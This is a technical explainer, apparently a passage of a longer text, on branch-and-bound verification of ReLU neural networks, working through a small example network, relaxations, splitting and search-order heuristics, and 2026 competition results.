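# Branch-and-bound verification of neural networks and why each query is usually solved from scratch

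## Neural network verification queries and activation phases

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network gives no bad output for any input in a chosen set. Testing can only sample the set, which contains infinitely many points when the inputs are real-valued. A verifier analyzes the whole set. If it finishes, it returns either a proof or a specific input that produces a bad output. The techniques come from the formal verification of ordinary software, and typical applications are aircraft controllers and image classifiers.

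Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the most successful tools currently use branch and bound. These tools compute conservative bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the query, the tools split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. In practice, people usually run many nearly identical queries on a network, but a standard verifier discards what it ruled out in one query before starting the next. How much it could have kept depends on how the queries and cases are defined.

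### Queries and their answers

A ReLU network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, which gives a number z. It then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a positive z goes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. The output layer usually omits the ReLU.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define a verification query on a network f by a pair (X, Y), where X is a set of allowed inputs and Y is a set of bad outputs. Linear inequalities normally describe both sets. The question is whether some x in X gives an f(x) in Y. The answer is SAT (for "satisfiable") if such an x exists and UNSAT otherwise.

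An UNSAT answer means the property holds. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, state the same problem in reverse, requiring every input that meets a precondition to give an output that meets a postcondition. Y is then the set of outputs the postcondition excludes. A SAT answer is easier for an outsider to check because it comes with a counterexample that anyone can run through the network. An UNSAT answer has no such single witness, because it depends on the verifier having accounted for all of X.

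In practice there is a third outcome, TIMEOUT, when the verifier reaches its time limit first. Nothing about the network follows from it.

The standard instance is local robustness. For an input x0 that the network classifies correctly, X contains every input whose coordinates are each within ε of those of x0, and Y contains the outputs for which another class scores highest. For an image and ε = 1/255, the query tests whether shifting every pixel by at most one brightness step can change the label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius as the largest ε for which the decision stays the same. An UNSAT answer at some ε bounds that radius from below and a counterexample bounds it from above, so finding the radius takes a series of queries that differ only in ε.

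### The example network

The following network is small enough to solve by hand. It has three inputs x1, x2 and x3, each in [−ε, ε], three ReLU neurons and one output:

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, z3 = x3

y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) + 0.5·ReLU(z3)

Outputs with y ≥ 2.5 are bad. This is a robustness query around the input (0, 0, 0), where y is 0.

The true maximum of y is 2.5ε. If z1 and z2 are both positive, they add up to 2·x1, because x2 cancels, and 2·x1 is at most 2ε. If only one is positive, it is at most 2ε by itself. So the first two terms never exceed 2ε in total. The third term never exceeds 0.5ε, and the input (ε, 0, ε) attains both limits at once.

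The query is therefore UNSAT for every ε below 1.0 and SAT from 1.0 upwards, with (1, 0, 1) as a counterexample, so the exact robustness radius is 1.0. At ε = 0.9 the largest possible output is 2.25, and the property holds by a small margin.

### Activation phases

A ReLU neuron with input z has two activation phases. It is active, written r, when z is positive, and it then outputs z. It is inactive, written ¬r, when z is negative, and it then outputs zero. Both phases give the same output at z = 0, so that point can be assigned to either.

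Phases are the only source of nonlinearity in the network. Fixing the phase of every neuron makes each ReLU either copy its input z or output 0, so the whole network becomes a linear function of its inputs. Each fixed phase also adds one linear inequality, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, that defines where the phase applies. The query is then a linear program, a search for a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities, which can be solved in polynomial time.

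The example network has three neurons and hence eight combinations of phases. At ε = 0.9 the eight linear programs give these maxima:

| Phases of neurons 1 and 2 | ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) | Largest y with r3 | Largest y with ¬r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1, r2 | 2·x1 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| r1, ¬r2 | x1 + x2 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| ¬r1, r2 | x1 − x2 | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| ¬r1, ¬r2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

None of them reaches 2.5, and together they cover every allowed input, so the table is a complete proof that the query is UNSAT.

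A verifier can often skip some of this work. Suppose it has computed that z lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u for all inputs in X. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. If l is negative and u is positive, the bounds don't determine the phase, and the neuron is called ambiguous (also "unstable" or "unfixed" in the literature). All three neurons in the example are ambiguous for every ε above 0 because their ranges are symmetric around zero. If x3 ranged over [0.1, 0.9] instead, neuron 3 would always be active and four cases would remain.

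With n ambiguous neurons, there are up to 2^n combinations of phases. There may be fewer because neurons share inputs and some combinations may contradict each other, though all eight occur in the example. This exponential growth makes the problem hard. The oldest standard benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90.

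### NP-completeness

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that deciding such queries is NP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues had announced the result earlier, but Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the original proof.

The first half, membership in NP, requires a short certificate for every SAT answer that a checker can confirm in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange use the phases as the certificate. One bit per ReLU is enough, since a linear program can settle the rest. The bad input itself may be too long to serve as a certificate, because writing down a real number can take any number of digits and the original argument set no limit on them. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the phases, and the problem is solvable in polynomial time for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed constant.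 The follow-up *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends NP membership to arbitrary piecewise-linear activation functions.

The second half shows hardness by translating a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a network. 3SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three terms each. Inputs stand for the truth values, and small groups of neurons compute NOT, OR and AND. The snag is that an input can take any value between 0 and 1, and the original device for excluding the values in between let some of them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

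max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and nowhere else. They also showed that hardness persists for networks with just one layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) gives a similar result for networks that are only four neurons wide, so a simpler architecture offers little escape.

Unless P = NP, therefore, no algorithm answers every query on every ReLU network in polynomial time. This worst-case result does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify at any particular ε, and experience with ACAS Xu suggests that some are not. Ladner and colleagues recall that verification times for its 186 queries originally ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The theorem also does not establish whether a query takes less computation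 once a verifier has solved a very similar one.

SAT answers have short certificates, but no general short certificate is known for UNSAT answers, and a proof may have to list many cases, as the table above does on a small scale. If any work is worth keeping from one query to the next, most of it is probably in the UNSAT proofs.

### Relaxation and the triangle bound

Verifiers avoid enumerating all the cases by using a relaxation to reason about many of them at once. A relaxation is a simpler problem that allows every behaviour of the network and some that the network cannot produce. Its maximum output is therefore at least as high as the network's true maximum. If the relaxation's maximum is below the bad outputs, the property holds.

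For an ambiguous neuron, the graph of ReLU between l and u is a bent line, flat up to 0 and then rising to the value u. The triangle relaxation replaces the bent line with the triangle between it and the straight line joining its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last expression is 0 at z = l and u at z = u, as it should be. All three constraints are linear, so one linear program can bound the whole network without fixing any neuron's phase. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes a slightly looser version that many tools use. This version keeps the upper line but has a single lower line αz, with an adjustable slope α between 0 and 1. Computers can propagate such pairs of lines through a network very quickly, layer by layer.

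In the example, z1 and z2 both range over [−2ε, 2ε], which gives each of them the upper line z/2 + ε. For z3, with range [−ε, ε], the line is z/2 + ε/2. Adding the three with their weights:

y ≤ (z1/2 + ε) + (z2/2 + ε) + 0.5·(z3/2 + ε/2) = x1 + 0.25·x3 + 2.25ε

The right-hand side is largest at x1 = x3 = ε, where it equals 3.5ε, while the true maximum is 2.5ε. At ε = 0.9 the relaxation gives a bound of 3.15, which is above 2.5, so it cannot prove the property even though the property holds. The bound also doesn't show that a bad input exists. At (ε, 0, ε) the first two neurons each output ε, but the relaxation allows each of them up to 1.5ε, and these two surpluses account for the whole error. The relaxation alone proves the property only for ε below 2.5/3.5, or about 0.714. Between there and 1.0 it is inconclusive.

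Ferrari and colleagues point out that any relaxation treating ReLUs one at a time has limited precision, and their verifier tightens the relaxation by adding constraints over several neurons together. In the example, one such constraint is enough. ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ x1 + ε holds for every allowed input and lowers the bound to exactly 2.5ε. On real networks, joint constraints take more computation and still leave gaps, so Ferrari and colleagues combine them with case splitting.

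### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every property it proves holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. The triangle relaxation alone is sound but incomplete, as the case ε = 0.9 shows. Solving all eight linear programs is sound and complete. Combining relaxation with splitting on phases is also complete for ReLU networks, because fixing a phase removes that neuron's triangle, and once every phase is fixed there is nothing left to relax. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used verifier of this sort. Completeness assumes unlimited time, so a complete verifier with a time limit can still return TIMEOUT.

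Results from the 2026 competition suggest how much splitting adds. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for counterexamples and then tries bounds from a relaxation, without splitting. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while the three best tools proved all 139. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples the network, estimates its output range from the samples and reports UNSAT if that range excludes a violation. It gave 115 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu without penalty, but its developer describes such answers as unsound because an unsampled input could produce an output outside the estimated range.

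A program can give wrong answers even if the algorithm it implements is sound. Ladner and colleagues give ten points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and they still recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real arithmetic, while the networks run in floating point, so rounding may give a borderline query, like the example at ε = 1.0, different answers on different machines.

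### Network sizes in 2026

The competition's networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but the largest is an image classifier, and its inclusion as a benchmark doesn't show that any tool handles it well. Results on individual benchmarks are a better guide to what the tools can verify. Tools can solve ACAS Xu, with about 13,000 parameters per network, within the competition's time limits. On two image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 160 of 200 robustness queries with a limit of 100 seconds each. That 80% probably understates the rate for typical images, because the benchmark's designers had removed images for which a simple relaxation already proves robustness.

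A larger sample comes from six image classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN ran 10,000 queries on each with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of the 60,000 (about 5%) timed out. At a radius of 2/255, widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.58% to 14.33%, but at 8/255, on networks trained for that larger radius, the share was about 1.3% for both widths. The number of neurons that stay ambiguous and how narrowly the property holds or fails probably matter more than parameter count.

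## How branch-and-bound searches the activation phases

Branch and bound is a compromise between enumerating every combination of phases and relying on a single relaxation. It applies the relaxation to large groups of combinations and fixes phases only in the groups where the relaxation fails. In 1960, Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published the general method for optimization problems with integer variables. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed that several earlier neural network verifiers were special cases of it.

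### The search loop

The verifier keeps a list of subproblems that it still has to settle. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a subproblem as a pair: a part of the input set X and a set of fixed phases. The list starts with a single entry, which is all of X with no phases fixed. The verifier then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subproblem from the list. If the list is empty, answer UNSAT.
2. Compute bounds on the output for the relaxation of this subproblem. One such computation is a bounding call.
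3. If the bounds rule out every bad output, close the subproblem and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, take the input at which the relaxation gives its worst output and run it through the real network. If the real output is bad, answer SAT and return this input as the counterexample.
5. If the real output is acceptable, the counterexample is spurious. Choose an ambiguous neuron and add two children to the list, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.

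In the example network, the result of step 4 depends on ε. At ε = 0.9, the relaxation reaches 3.15 at the input (0.9, 0, 0.9), but the real output there is only 2.25, so the search continues. At ε = 1.0, the relaxation reaches 3.5 at (1, 0, 1), where the real output of 2.5 is bad, so the search ends with SAT after one call.

The subproblems form a binary tree with the original query at its root. A node's trail consists of the phases fixed on the path from the root to that node. If the verifier splits only on neurons, every subproblem has the same input set X, so the trail alone identifies the subproblem.

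Bunel and colleagues write the loop as a minimization that records the best value found so far and discards any subproblem whose bound rules out a better one. In a verification query, the threshold for a bad output is known from the start, so the verifier can compare each bound with that threshold and doesn't need to find the exact minimum.

Practical tools try faster methods before they build a tree. In the experiments in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), α,β-CROWN first ran an adversarial attack, a fast search for a counterexample that may not find one even if it exists. It then computed bounds without splitting. Only queries that neither step resolved went on to branch and bound.

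### Why closed leaves prove the property

If the verifier closes every leaf of the tree by proving it UNSAT, the whole query is UNSAT, because a bad output at any input x in X would keep at least one leaf open. At each split, the neuron's value z at x is at least 0 or at most 0, so x satisfies the constraint of at least one child. Following such children from the root leads to a leaf whose constraints x satisfies. The relaxation at that leaf allows every real behavior of the network under those constraints, including the bad output at x, so the verifier cannot close the leaf.

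The search also always ends, because each split fixes one more neuron. With n ambiguous neurons, a path from the root has at most n splits, so the tree has at most 2^n leaves and 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes. At a leaf where every phase is fixed, an exact bound either rules out a bad output or comes with a real counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) bases its correctness proof on the same facts: the bounds are sound, the leaves cover all cases, and the number of neurons is finite.

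A bad choice of which neuron to split or which subproblem to process first can make the search exponentially longer, but it can't make the answer wrong. Researchers can therefore make these choices with guesses, random selection or trained models without weakening the proof.

### The example tree at ε = 0.9

Suppose the verifier splits neuron 3 first, then neuron 1, then neuron 2. It needs a bound below 2.5 to close a subproblem.

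| Call | Trail | Upper bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (root) | 3.15 | split on neuron 3 |
| 2 | ¬r3 | 2.70 | split on neuron 1 |
| 3 | ¬r3, ¬r1 | 1.80 | closed |
| 4 | ¬r3, r1 | 2.70 | split on neuron 2 |
| 5 | ¬r3, r1, ¬r2 | 1.80 | closed |
| 6 | ¬r3, r1, r2 | 1.80 | closed |
| 7 | r3 | 3.15 | split on neuron 1 |
| 8 | r3, ¬r1 | 2.25 | closed |
| 9 | r3, r1 | 3.15 | split on neuron 2 |
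| 10 | r3, r1, ¬r2 | 2.25 | closed |
| 11 | r3, r1, r2 | 2.25 | closed |

The search takes 11 bounding calls and closes 6 leaves. The other five calls only establish that the verifier has to split again.

Call 4 shows how a split can leave the bound unchanged. With neuron 1 active, its output is exactly z1, while neuron 2 keeps its upper line z2/2 + 0.9:

y ≤ z1 + z2/2 + 0.9 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.9

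This is largest at x1 = x2 = 0.9, where it equals 2.70, the same as before the split. Neuron 1 no longer contributes any error, but z2 is 0 at this input and the relaxation still lets neuron 2 output 0.9. The error now comes entirely from neuron 2, and only splitting neuron 2 removes it.

Enumerating all eight combinations of phases would have taken eight linear programs, slightly fewer than branch and bound needs with this splitting order. Branch and bound saves work when it closes subproblems high in the tree, but here it closes only two leaves before the last level.

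### Bounds under split constraints

Fixing a neuron's phase removes its triangle and adds the inequality z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, which can tighten the bounds of other neurons and sometimes fix their phases too. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give a two-neuron example with inputs x1 in [−1, 1] and x2 in [0, 1], where the neurons receive 2·x1 and x1 − x2. If the first neuron is inactive, x1 can't be positive, so x1 − x2 can't be positive and the second neuron must also be inactive. If the verifier splits the second neuron first, the active case fixes the first neuron as active, because x1 must be at least x2, which is never negative.

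The most direct way to bound a subproblem is to give all the constraints to a linear programming solver. This makes full use of the split inequalities and gives the best bound available from the chosen relaxation, but it is slow. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) describes the usual compromise of that time, which was to compute rough, fast bounds for the neurons inside the network and solve a linear program only for the final output. Bunel and colleagues found that solving linear programs was a bottleneck, and that the time it takes can grow sharply with network size.

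Bound propagation computes bounds without the solver. It starts at the output and replaces each neuron with its upper or lower line, layer by layer, until only a linear function of the inputs remains. The maximum of that function over a box is easy to compute because each input can be set to one end of its range. On its own, this procedure ignores the split inequalities. β-CROWN (Shiqi Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds them back with one multiplier per split. α,β-CROWN takes part of its name from this method.

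Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on a linear function g(x) in a subproblem where neuron j is inactive, so z_j ≤ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the term −β·z_j is then at least 0, and so

g(x) ≤ g(x) − β·z_j

If neuron j is active, the added term is +β·z_j instead. The verifier adds one such term for each split. The maximum of the right-hand side over the whole input box is a valid bound for the subproblem, and a good choice of β makes it much lower than the maximum of g alone.

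The case ¬r1, ¬r2 of the example network shows the effect. Its constraints are x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and together they mean that x1 can't be positive. Bound propagation without multipliers only knows the box and lets x1 rise to 0.9. With β = 1/2 for both splits, the bound becomes

x1 − (x1 + x2)/2 − (x1 − x2)/2 = 0

which is the exact limit. The 11-call tree closes ¬r1 before it splits neuron 2, so it never reaches this case, and none of its bounds would change without multipliers. In a deeper network, a quantity like x1 could be the input of another neuron, and the tighter bound might settle that neuron's phase.

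Ferrari and colleagues, who use the same multipliers, point out that every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound. The verifier can therefore improve the multipliers and the adjustable slopes α by gradient steps and stop after any number of them, although stopping early gives a looser bound. The calculation also supplies the candidate for step 4 of the search loop, which is the input that maximizes the final linear function. The verifier runs this input through the real network.

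This form of bounding suits GPUs because propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications. All subproblems of a query share the network's weight matrices and differ only in slopes, multipliers and fixed phases, so a GPU can bound many of them in one batch, much faster than bounding them separately. A verifier with looser bounds and large batches can therefore close more of the tree per second than one that solves a precise linear program at each node.

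Batching also makes the number of bounding calls a less reliable measure of effort. Ferrari and colleagues note that the number of subproblems often approximates total bounding time well, but a half-empty GPU can process more subproblems with little extra time. The GPU is typically underfilled near the root, where the list has only a few subproblems. A method that avoids 20% of the calls may therefore save more or less than 20% of the time, depending on which calls it avoids.

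*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses the split inequalities in another way, to cut away parts of the input region that don't matter for a subproblem. In the case ¬r1, ¬r2 above, the half of the box with positive x1 is irrelevant. The method also uses the inequalities to tighten bounds inside the network, without calling a linear programming solver. The paper reports up to 96% fewer subproblems on some instances. This is a best case, but it suggests that simpler bounding methods leave much of the information in the splits unused.

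### Choosing the neuron to split

The 11-call tree starts with a bad choice, splitting neuron 3. This leaves the bound at 3.15 on one side and lowers it to 2.70 on the other, which isn't enough to close either half. The verifier then has to split neurons 1 and 2 in both halves, so each half takes five calls.

If the verifier splits neuron 1 first, the case ¬r1 has a bound of 2.25 and closes immediately, although neuron 3 is still ambiguous. The case r1 stays at 3.15, and splitting neuron 2 closes both of its children at 2.25. The search takes 5 calls and never splits neuron 3. Davis and colleagues warn that poor choices near the top of the tree duplicate work, and the duplication compounds. If every branch began with ten useless splits, the verifier would run the 5-call search 1,024 times, for a total of 6,143 calls including those for the useless splits.

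#### Scores and trial splits

The most thorough rule is strong branching. The verifier tries splitting each ambiguous neuron, bounds both children and chooses the neuron with the best result. At the root of the example, this takes six calls for three neurons and correctly selects neuron 1 or 2. At the next split, two candidates remain and take four calls. Including the root, strong branching uses 11 calls, even if the verifier reuses the bounds of the children it selects. The tree shrinks from 11 nodes to 5, but the extra calls for the trials cancel the saving. On a network with thousands of ambiguous neurons, the trials would take far more calls than they save.

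Most verifiers use scores that take less computation. BaBSR, from Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much the output bound would improve if each neuron's phase were known, using bounds the verifier already has. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), from Alessandro De Palma and colleagues in 2021, shortlists neurons with BaBSR, then tries a real split on each. α,β-CROWN used FSB as its standard rule before the lookahead experiments of 2026. Marabou offers several rules, including polarity, which favors neurons whose range is balanced around zero. Polarity wouldn't help in the example because all three ranges are perfectly balanced.

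Ferrari and colleagues add that the split with the largest expected improvement isn't always the best, because some splits take longer to process. Their Cost Adjusted Branching adjusts each split's expected improvement for its expected computation.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) proposes using the spurious counterexample from step 4 to choose where to split. For each neuron, the verifier measures the gap between the relaxation's upper line and the real ReLU at that input, and splits where the gap is largest. At (0.9, 0, 0.9) in the example, neurons 1 and 2 each have a gap of 0.45 and neuron 3 has none, so the rule avoids the bad first split. The paper describes existing heuristics as ignoring the counterexample. That seems too broad, because Swisa and Katz list an older rule, Sum of Infeasibilities, that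 selects neurons whose values in the current relaxed solution most strongly violate the ReLU.

#### Lookahead

Davis and colleagues extend trial splits to a second level. The verifier splits a candidate neuron, splits another neuron in each child, and scores the candidate by the results. In Marabou, the score is a·b/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of other neurons settled in the two branches. A split that settles 5 on each side scores about 2.3, while one that settles 9 and 1 scores about 0.8, so the score favors balanced splits. Because this takes extra computation, the verifier does it only for the top five levels of the tree and then returns to its usual rule.

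The trials can also reveal the phases of other neurons. If another neuron has a lower bound of at least 0 in both trial branches, it must be active in the original subproblem, since the two branches cover every case. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou, where it cut the average time on one benchmark from 147.6 to 114.9 seconds. They don't use it in α,β-CROWN because its adjustable slopes can make some bounds looser after a split, and the argument then fails.

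In Marabou, lookahead helped most on NAP, a set of 235 queries whose input regions are defined by patterns of activation phases. With BaBSR as the base rule, it raised the number of queries solved within 30 minutes each from 30 to 47. With other lookahead settings, Marabou solved between 36 and 47, so the benefit depends on tuning. On NN4Sys, a benchmark of 120 queries about networks used in computer systems, lookahead raised the number solved from 82 to 94 with Marabou's own pseudo-impact rule but left it at 80 with BaBSR. On four networks for handwritten digits, with 500 queries each, the change ranged from 3 fewer queries solved to 11 more. Lookahead cut the solving time for one hard query from 538 to 66 seconds but raised it for an easy one from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds.

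Davis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 1,072 queries about six image classifiers, using an A100 GPU. Better splitting raised the number solved only from 617 to 619. On the UNSAT queries that needed a search tree, the average speedup per network was between 15% and 24%. This is a stricter test than the one in Marabou because FSB already includes one level of trial splits. The results suggest that better splitting now saves moderate time in the strongest tool but rarely lets it solve queries it could not solve before.

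#### Learned choices

Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching without running the trials. It takes the network under verification as input and returns a score for each neuron. On several convolutional networks, it roughly halved both the number of branches and the verification time compared with the best hand-designed rule of 2019. A model trained on small networks also worked on larger ones.

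Swisa and Katz train a model for long series of queries on the same network. The model first learns to imitate Marabou's existing rules, then improves by reinforcement learning, where splits that produce larger subtrees receive larger penalties. They trained it on about 5% of the ACAS Xu queries and tested it on ACAS Xu with a one-hour limit per query. All the rules they compared used pseudo-impact for the first three splits.

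| Splitting rule | Solved, 170 safety queries | Average time (s) | Solved, 2,970 robustness queries | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

Swisa and Katz report that the learned rule reduces time by up to 56% compared with pseudo-impact, the weakest rule here. Compared with the best alternative, it reduces time by about 10% on the safety queries and 6% on the robustness queries. The learned rule also used more solver iterations on average than polarity did in both tests, so smaller searches alone probably don't explain the time saved.

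Even a small percentage saving can be worthwhile over a long series of queries. Training the rule took about two hours for each of the two test sets. Compared with polarity, the learned rule saved about 3.7 hours over the 170 safety queries and about 17 hours over the 2,970 robustness queries. The rule carries experience about which splits work from one query to the next, but it doesn't carry the cases that an earlier search ruled out, so each new query still starts with an empty tree.

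### Splitting the input region

The verifier can also divide X, usually by cutting the range of one input in half. This doesn't fix any phase directly, but the neurons have narrower ranges over each smaller region, so the triangles shrink and some neurons stop being ambiguous.

In the example at ε = 0.9, suppose the verifier always halves the range of x1. The half with negative x1 has a bound of 1.65 and closes. The half from 0 to 0.9 has a bound of 2.85, so the verifier cuts it at 0.45. The lower part closes at 2.07, while the upper part stays open at 2.61. Cutting the upper part at 0.675 gives bounds of 2.20 and 2.45, so the search ends after 7 calls. That is fewer calls than the 11-call tree but more than splitting neurons 1 and 2 takes.

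When the property is closer to failing, at ε = 0.999, halving x1 takes 21 calls because the last slice has to be thin enough for the remaining error to fit within a margin of 0.0025. Splitting neurons 1 and 2 still takes 5 calls, since it removes their error entirely instead of shrinking it.

The number of inputs usually matters more. ACAS Xu networks have five, so a few cuts per input can produce small regions. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072, and halving the range of one hardly changes anything. Ferrari and colleagues call input splitting inefficient for networks with many inputs and split only neurons, because Bunel and colleagues had found this far more efficient. The pair in the definition from *Closing the Loop* allows both kinds of split in the same tree. Zhou and colleagues' clipping also works with either kind.

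### The order of visits

The verifier must also choose which open subproblem to process next. Storing the subproblems in a queue gives breadth-first search, which finishes each level before going deeper, while a stack gives depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end.

For an UNSAT query, the order in which subproblems are explored does not change the number of calls if the splitting rule depends only on the subproblem, because every leaf has to be closed. The example takes 11 calls in any order. For a SAT query, the search ends at the first real counterexample, so a good order can avoid most of the tree.

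In *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each open node is to contain a counterexample. This score rises with the amount by which the node's bound violates the property. It also rises with depth, because a deep node that remains open contains less relaxation error. Their tool, ABONN, explores the tree by Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly follows high scores but sometimes explores neglected branches. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, ABONN solved 397 of 552 robustness queries for five image classifiers, while breadth-first search with the same bounds and splitting rule solved 230.

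Zhang and colleagues use the same score in a later tool, Oliva. Its greedy version always takes the highest-scoring branch, and another version makes more random choices early in the search. The greedy version solved 539 of 690 queries, while breadth-first search solved 276. More than half of the breadth-first trees for these 690 queries had between 50 and 1,000 nodes. The median speedup was 2.2 and the largest was 81. The gains were concentrated in three networks for color images. On the two digit networks the median speedups were only 1.04 and 1.10, and in the worst case Oliva took about 50 times as long as breadth-first search. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that changing the order doesn't reduce performance.

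As expected, both tools gain mainly on SAT queries. Fukuda and colleagues also saw some improvement on UNSAT queries for one of the larger networks. They attribute it to an interaction between the visiting order and the splitting rule, which they hadn't yet studied in detail.

The comparisons with α,β-CROWN need more caution. It solved 307 of Zhang and colleagues' 690 queries, far fewer than Oliva, but it ran on an eight-core CPU machine without the GPU its bounding method is designed for. Several of the same researchers later got a different ranking when they ran both tools on 500 queries for the same five networks, again on an eight-core machine (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*). Oliva found 44 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN only 7, but α,β-CROWN proved 364 properties and Oliva only 284. The proportion of SAT queries in a test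 set can therefore decide which tool looks better. An adversarial attack before the search would find some of these counterexamples without any tree, so the practical benefit of a better search order is probably smaller than the solved counts suggest.

### Skipping nodes on a branch

Changing the order doesn't avoid the inner nodes of an UNSAT tree, which account for 5 of the 11 calls in the example. Ren and colleagues try to skip them with BMiner, a tool that fixes several neurons at once and bounds only the resulting deeper node. If that node closes, BMiner searches the same branch for the shallowest node that also closes, so that it doesn't prove the property in needlessly small pieces.

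The trail determines which cases remain. If BMiner closes (r3, r1, r2) in the example, it must still check (¬r3), then (r3, ¬r1), and finally (r3, r1, ¬r2). These three cases and the closed node cover every input. A verifier that always chose the right depth would need only six calls, one for each leaf.

One version of BMiner finds the depth by exponential search, doubling the length of its jumps until a node closes. A second version extrapolates from the bounds. At the root of the example, the bound exceeds the threshold of 2.5 by 0.65, and fixing ¬r3 reduces this excess to 0.20. At this rate, the excess would reach zero after 0.65/0.45, or about 1.4 splits, so BMiner would try depth 2 next. The branch does close at depth 2 when ¬r1 is the second phase. Along r3 the bound doesn't change, so the slope gives no estimate.

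Both versions rely on bounds never getting worse along a branch. This holds for linear programs with the triangle relaxation, but not always for α,β-CROWN, which chooses new slopes α for each subproblem and may end up with a worse bound. Ren and colleagues found that on four of the five networks, the bound never got worse on at least 97% of the branches. On the fifth, this was true of only 72% of the branches, although 97% of the individual steps did not worsen the bound. A step that worsens the bound can lead to unnecessary calls but not to a wrong answer, because BMiner closes a node only on the basis of a sound bound.

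The extrapolating version reduced the average time by 17% to 29% per network compared with α,β-CROWN. On single queries, the change in time ranged from a 45% reduction to a 17% increase. Ren and colleagues attribute the increase to overshooting the right depth and having to go back. Exponential search saved only about 4%. Within the 1,000-second limit, the extrapolating version proved 373 of the 500 properties, nine more than α,β-CROWN.

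## Which results of one search hold for another query

A search ends with SAT, UNSAT or TIMEOUT, but the verifier computes much more than this answer. The 11-call search at ε = 0.9, for example, ruled out six groups of phase combinations and computed bounds for every neuron. How a second query on the same network differs from the first determines which of these results can be reused, which must be checked first, and which would produce a wrong answer.

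### What a search leaves behind

The search state is everything a verifier has computed during a search. It usually includes:

- the tree of splits, with five splits and six leaves in the 11-call search;
- a conflict for each closed leaf, which is the set of phases on the leaf's trail;
- lower and upper bounds for the neurons, such as −1.8 ≤ z1 ≤ 1.8 at the root;
- cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation without excluding any counterexample;
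- solver data, such as the multipliers behind each bound;
- a counterexample, if the verifier found one.

The leaf (¬r3, r1, r2) closes with a bound of 1.80, so no input with those phases gives a bad output at ε = 0.9. Elsaleh and colleagues store this result as the conflict clause r3 ∨ ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2, which requires at least one of the three phases to differ. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) turns closed leaves into cutting planes. If a1, a2 and a3 are 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones, the same conflict becomes the cutting plane a1 + a2 − a3 ≤ 1.

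Cutting planes can also come from outside the search. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) takes them from a mixed-integer programming solver, a general tool for optimization problems where some variables must be whole numbers. The constraint ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ x1 + ε, which made the relaxation exact in the example, is also a cutting plane.

Even within one query, some of these results hold in only part of the search. A neuron bound computed below the root may depend on the phases fixed on the path to that node. If the verifier also splits the input region, a conflict found in one part of the region may not hold in another.

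### Series of related queries

#### Robustness radius

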